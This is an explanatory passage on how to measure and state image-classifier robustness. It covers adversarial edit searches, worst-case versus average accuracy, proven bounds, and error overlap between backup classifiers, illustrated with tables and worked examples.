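The trend largely held even though Song and colleagues chose their edits using each classifier's own scores, which could have removed it. The table compares published clean accuracies with the share of photographs for which the search found no successful edit.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Photographs with no successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision | 84.2% | 22.1% |
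| ConvNeXt | 84.1% | 12.8% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 10.7% |
| DeiT | 82.0% | 12.0% |
| Vision Mamba | 80.5% | 9.1% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet | 79.8% | 4.1% |
| Adversarially trained Inception | 78.0% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 5.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9, though this is a rough estimate because there are only eight classifiers and several are nearly tied. Clean accuracy was still a good guide to which classifiers would best resist the search, but the search fooled even the best of them on more than three quarters of the photographs.

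The accuracy trend is compatible with reusable weaknesses. It predicts which model will do better in fog, for example, but the best model's accuracy there could be 80% or 30% and still fit a perfectly regular line.

Effective robustness can't reveal a weakness that all the baseline models share, because the accuracy predicted from those models already reflects it. If every baseline model fails on half of all foggy pictures, a new model that does the same has an effective robustness of about zero. Finding the weakness requires an outside standard, such as people's accuracy on the same pictures. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so whatever makes ImageNetV2 harder for classifiers seems to have little effect on people.

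### Equal averages, different failures

An average can also hide a weakness within a single model. In the next example, model M makes errors equally often under all five conditions, while model N makes most of its errors in fog.

| Condition | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80% | 95% |
| New background | 80% | 95% |
| New material | 80% | 95% |
| Snow | 80% | 95% |
| Fog | 80% | 20% |
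| Average of the five | 80% | 80% |
| Worst type | 80% | 20% |
| Weighted for a foggy harbour | 80% | 65% |
| Weighted for a desert road | 80% | 94% |

The last two rows weight each accuracy by how often the condition occurs. If 40% of the harbour's pictures are foggy, N's accuracy there is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 95% = 65%. On the desert road, only 1% of pictures are foggy. N is the better choice wherever fewer than 20% of the pictures are foggy, unless errors in fog are especially serious.

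Ibrahim and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. Three of the models they retrained in full had the same accuracy, 84.4%, on objects in their standard setting.

| Model | Loss from a new background | Loss from a new size |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer, larger training set | 15.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Vision transformer, smaller training set | 14.4 points | 17.0 points |
| Vision transformer, larger training set | 9.8 points | 18.0 points |

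The model that was most robust to new backgrounds was the least robust to new sizes. The differences in the second column are small, but the models' equal starting accuracy did not predict the large difference in the first.

Language-model benchmarks have a similar problem. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, removed very similar questions from 19 benchmarks. Overall accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks where models did about equally well across topics, but it often changed significantly where their performance varied by topic.

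### Four claims about robustness

Statements about robustness often mix up four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a stated distribution | A random sample of that distribution, with correct labels |
| Accuracy under random changes of a stated type | Changes drawn at random from a stated range, and the model's accuracy before them |
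| Worst accuracy found by a search with a stated budget | The permitted changes, the search method, the limit on attempts and a label check on every success |
| A proven bound over a defined set of changes | An exact definition of the set, and a proof or exhaustive test that covers all of it |

A search for harmful changes gives an upper limit on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, and a proof gives a lower limit, provided both cover the same photographs and the same set of changes. Suppose a classifier has 85% accuracy under random fog. For 40% of the photographs, a search finds a fog setting that causes an error, so the worst-case accuracy is at most 60%. A proof shows that no permitted fog can cause an error on 35% of the photographs, so the worst-case accuracy is at least 35%. The 85% measures accuracy under typical fog and is weak evidence about the worst case.

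Song and colleagues' search gives only an upper limit on a classifier's worst accuracy. For Swin, the lowest accuracy it found was 10.7%, apparently counting only photographs that Swin initially classified correctly. Without a proven lower limit, the true worst accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 10.7%. The upper limit also depends on the plausibility check.

A failed search does not raise the lower limit on robustness, because the search may have missed the harmful changes. If one edit in 1,000 fools a classifier, 100 random attempts will miss every such edit about 90% of the time. The AdvFlow attack succeeded far more often on networks where it had thousands of queries than on those where it had only 100. Someone who had stopped the longer tests after 100 queries would have badly overestimated the networks' robustness.

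If a classifier makes no errors on 100 randomly drawn edits of a photograph, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of edits drawn the same way would fool it. This calculation doesn't work for a guided search, in which later edits depend on earlier results.

A proof of robustness has to cover untested changes too. Suppose fog strength runs from 0 to 1, and we test a photograph at every step of 0.1. At each step, the correct label's score leads every other score by at least 0.3. The classifier could still make an error at an untested strength, such as 0.47. But suppose we can also prove that the lead changes by at most 5 per unit of fog strength. Every strength in the range is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the lead can fall by at most 0.25 from its tested value. It therefore stays at or above 0.05, and no fog strength in the range can cause an error on this photograph.

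An exhaustive test can also prove a bound if the set of changes is finite. Someone with enough computing time could try all of Volpi and Murino's three-step chains of colour operations on a photograph. An instruction such as "place the scene in heavy fog" does not define a finite set, because countless different pictures would satisfy it. Fixing the editor, its random seed and a list of instructions would make the set finite, but the bound would cover only the pictures in that set. None of the tests of edited scenes in earlier sections provides a proven bound.

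### Why a backup classifier may not help much

Shared failures matter most when people rely on several models to catch each other's errors. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 10% of pictures. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pictures. If they always fail on the same pictures, both are wrong on 10%, and the backup catches nothing. In between, the share depends on error consistency, or kappa:

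share both get wrong = e² + kappa × e × (1 − e)

Here e is each model's error rate. The table gives results for 1,000 pictures. Its last column is calculated as if the models always give the same wrong label when both are wrong.

| Relation between the errors | Both wrong | First model's errors that the second avoids | Correct when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 90 of 100 | 98.8% |
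| Kappa 0.5 | 55 | 45 of 100 | 94.0% |
| Kappa 0.7 | 73 | 27 of 100 | 92.3% |
| Complete overlap | 100 | 0 of 100 | 90.0% |

As described earlier, some groups of similar ImageNet networks have a kappa of about 0.7. When two such models with 90% accuracy agree, their answer is correct only about 92% of the time. Mania and Sra report that ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about a picture about 25 percentage points more often than independent models would be. For two models with 75% accuracy, this means both fail on about 19% of pictures instead of 6%.

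A shared weakness can produce this overlap even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose 10% of pictures are foggy, and each model misclassifies 55% of the foggy pictures and 5% of the others. Each model's overall error rate is then 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both fail on

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of pictures

The joint failure rate is more than three times the 1% expected from the overall error rates. About 93% of the joint failures happen in fog, where the backup is most needed.

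Combining models may help with some misleading cues more than others. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) separates cues linked to one wrong class, such as the sea for "ship", from cues loosely linked to several classes. Combining several networks helped with the loosely linked cues, perhaps because these cues lead each network to a different wrong answer, whereas the sea leads them all to "ship".

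Agreement between models is more reliable for comparing models than for checking single answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used it to predict models' accuracy under a shift without labels, and the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the true one on ImageNet-R. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contain misleading cues, models agree more often than their accuracy would suggest, so accuracy estimates based on agreement will be too high.

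A system can also pass a picture to a person when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Accuracy alone doesn't show how well this works. As Wei and colleagues point out, a change such as blur may leave the answer right but push the confidence below the threshold, so the system rejects a correct answer. The change may also produce a wrong answer that the system still accepts.

### Rewriting "model A is robust to weather"

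The sentence "model A is robust to weather" could mean any of the four claims, and "weather" could mean only fog. It also leaves out how strong the weather was. Judging by the CNS-Bench results, almost any model could pass or fail depending on the strength.

Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between models' effective robustness to computed corruptions, including fog and snow, and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs. A good result with computed fog is therefore weak evidence about new photographs in general, and claims about real fog should be tested on photographs of it.

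The labels need checking even in a new test set, because Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's labelling errors carry over into test sets derived from it. They also warn against comparing results under different scoring rules. When a photograph has several correct labels, scores will be higher if the test accepts any of them than if it accepts only one, as is usual.

With invented results, a more complete version of the sentence might read:

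An image editor [name and version] added fog to 2,000 ImageNet validation photographs, at a strength drawn at random from three published levels. Three people who saw only the edited pictures confirmed that each still showed the object in its label. Model A's accuracy fell by 8 points (95% interval 6.5 to 9.5), from 84% to 76%. The model went from right to wrong on 10% of the photographs and from wrong to right on 2%. In a separate test, a search with at most 100 queries per photograph found a fog edit that made the model misclassify 45% of the photographs it had first classified correctly (95% interval 43% to 47%). The same three people checked the label of every successful edit. The tests did not include snow, rain or real fog.

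This version makes two of the four claims, one about random fog and one about the worst fog a search could find. Together, they show that the model handles typical fog fairly well but that harmful fog is still easy to find for almost half of the photographs.

The intervals account only for chance in the choice of photographs. Ponnock calculated such intervals for three pairs of training runs, in which the difference between two training methods, measured as a ratio, was 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018. The interval for the smallest difference, 0.007 to 0.029, excludes the other two. Much of the variation arose because an automatic rule stopped some runs earlier than others. Testing a claim about a training method, rather than about one finished model, therefore requires repeating the training as well as the test.
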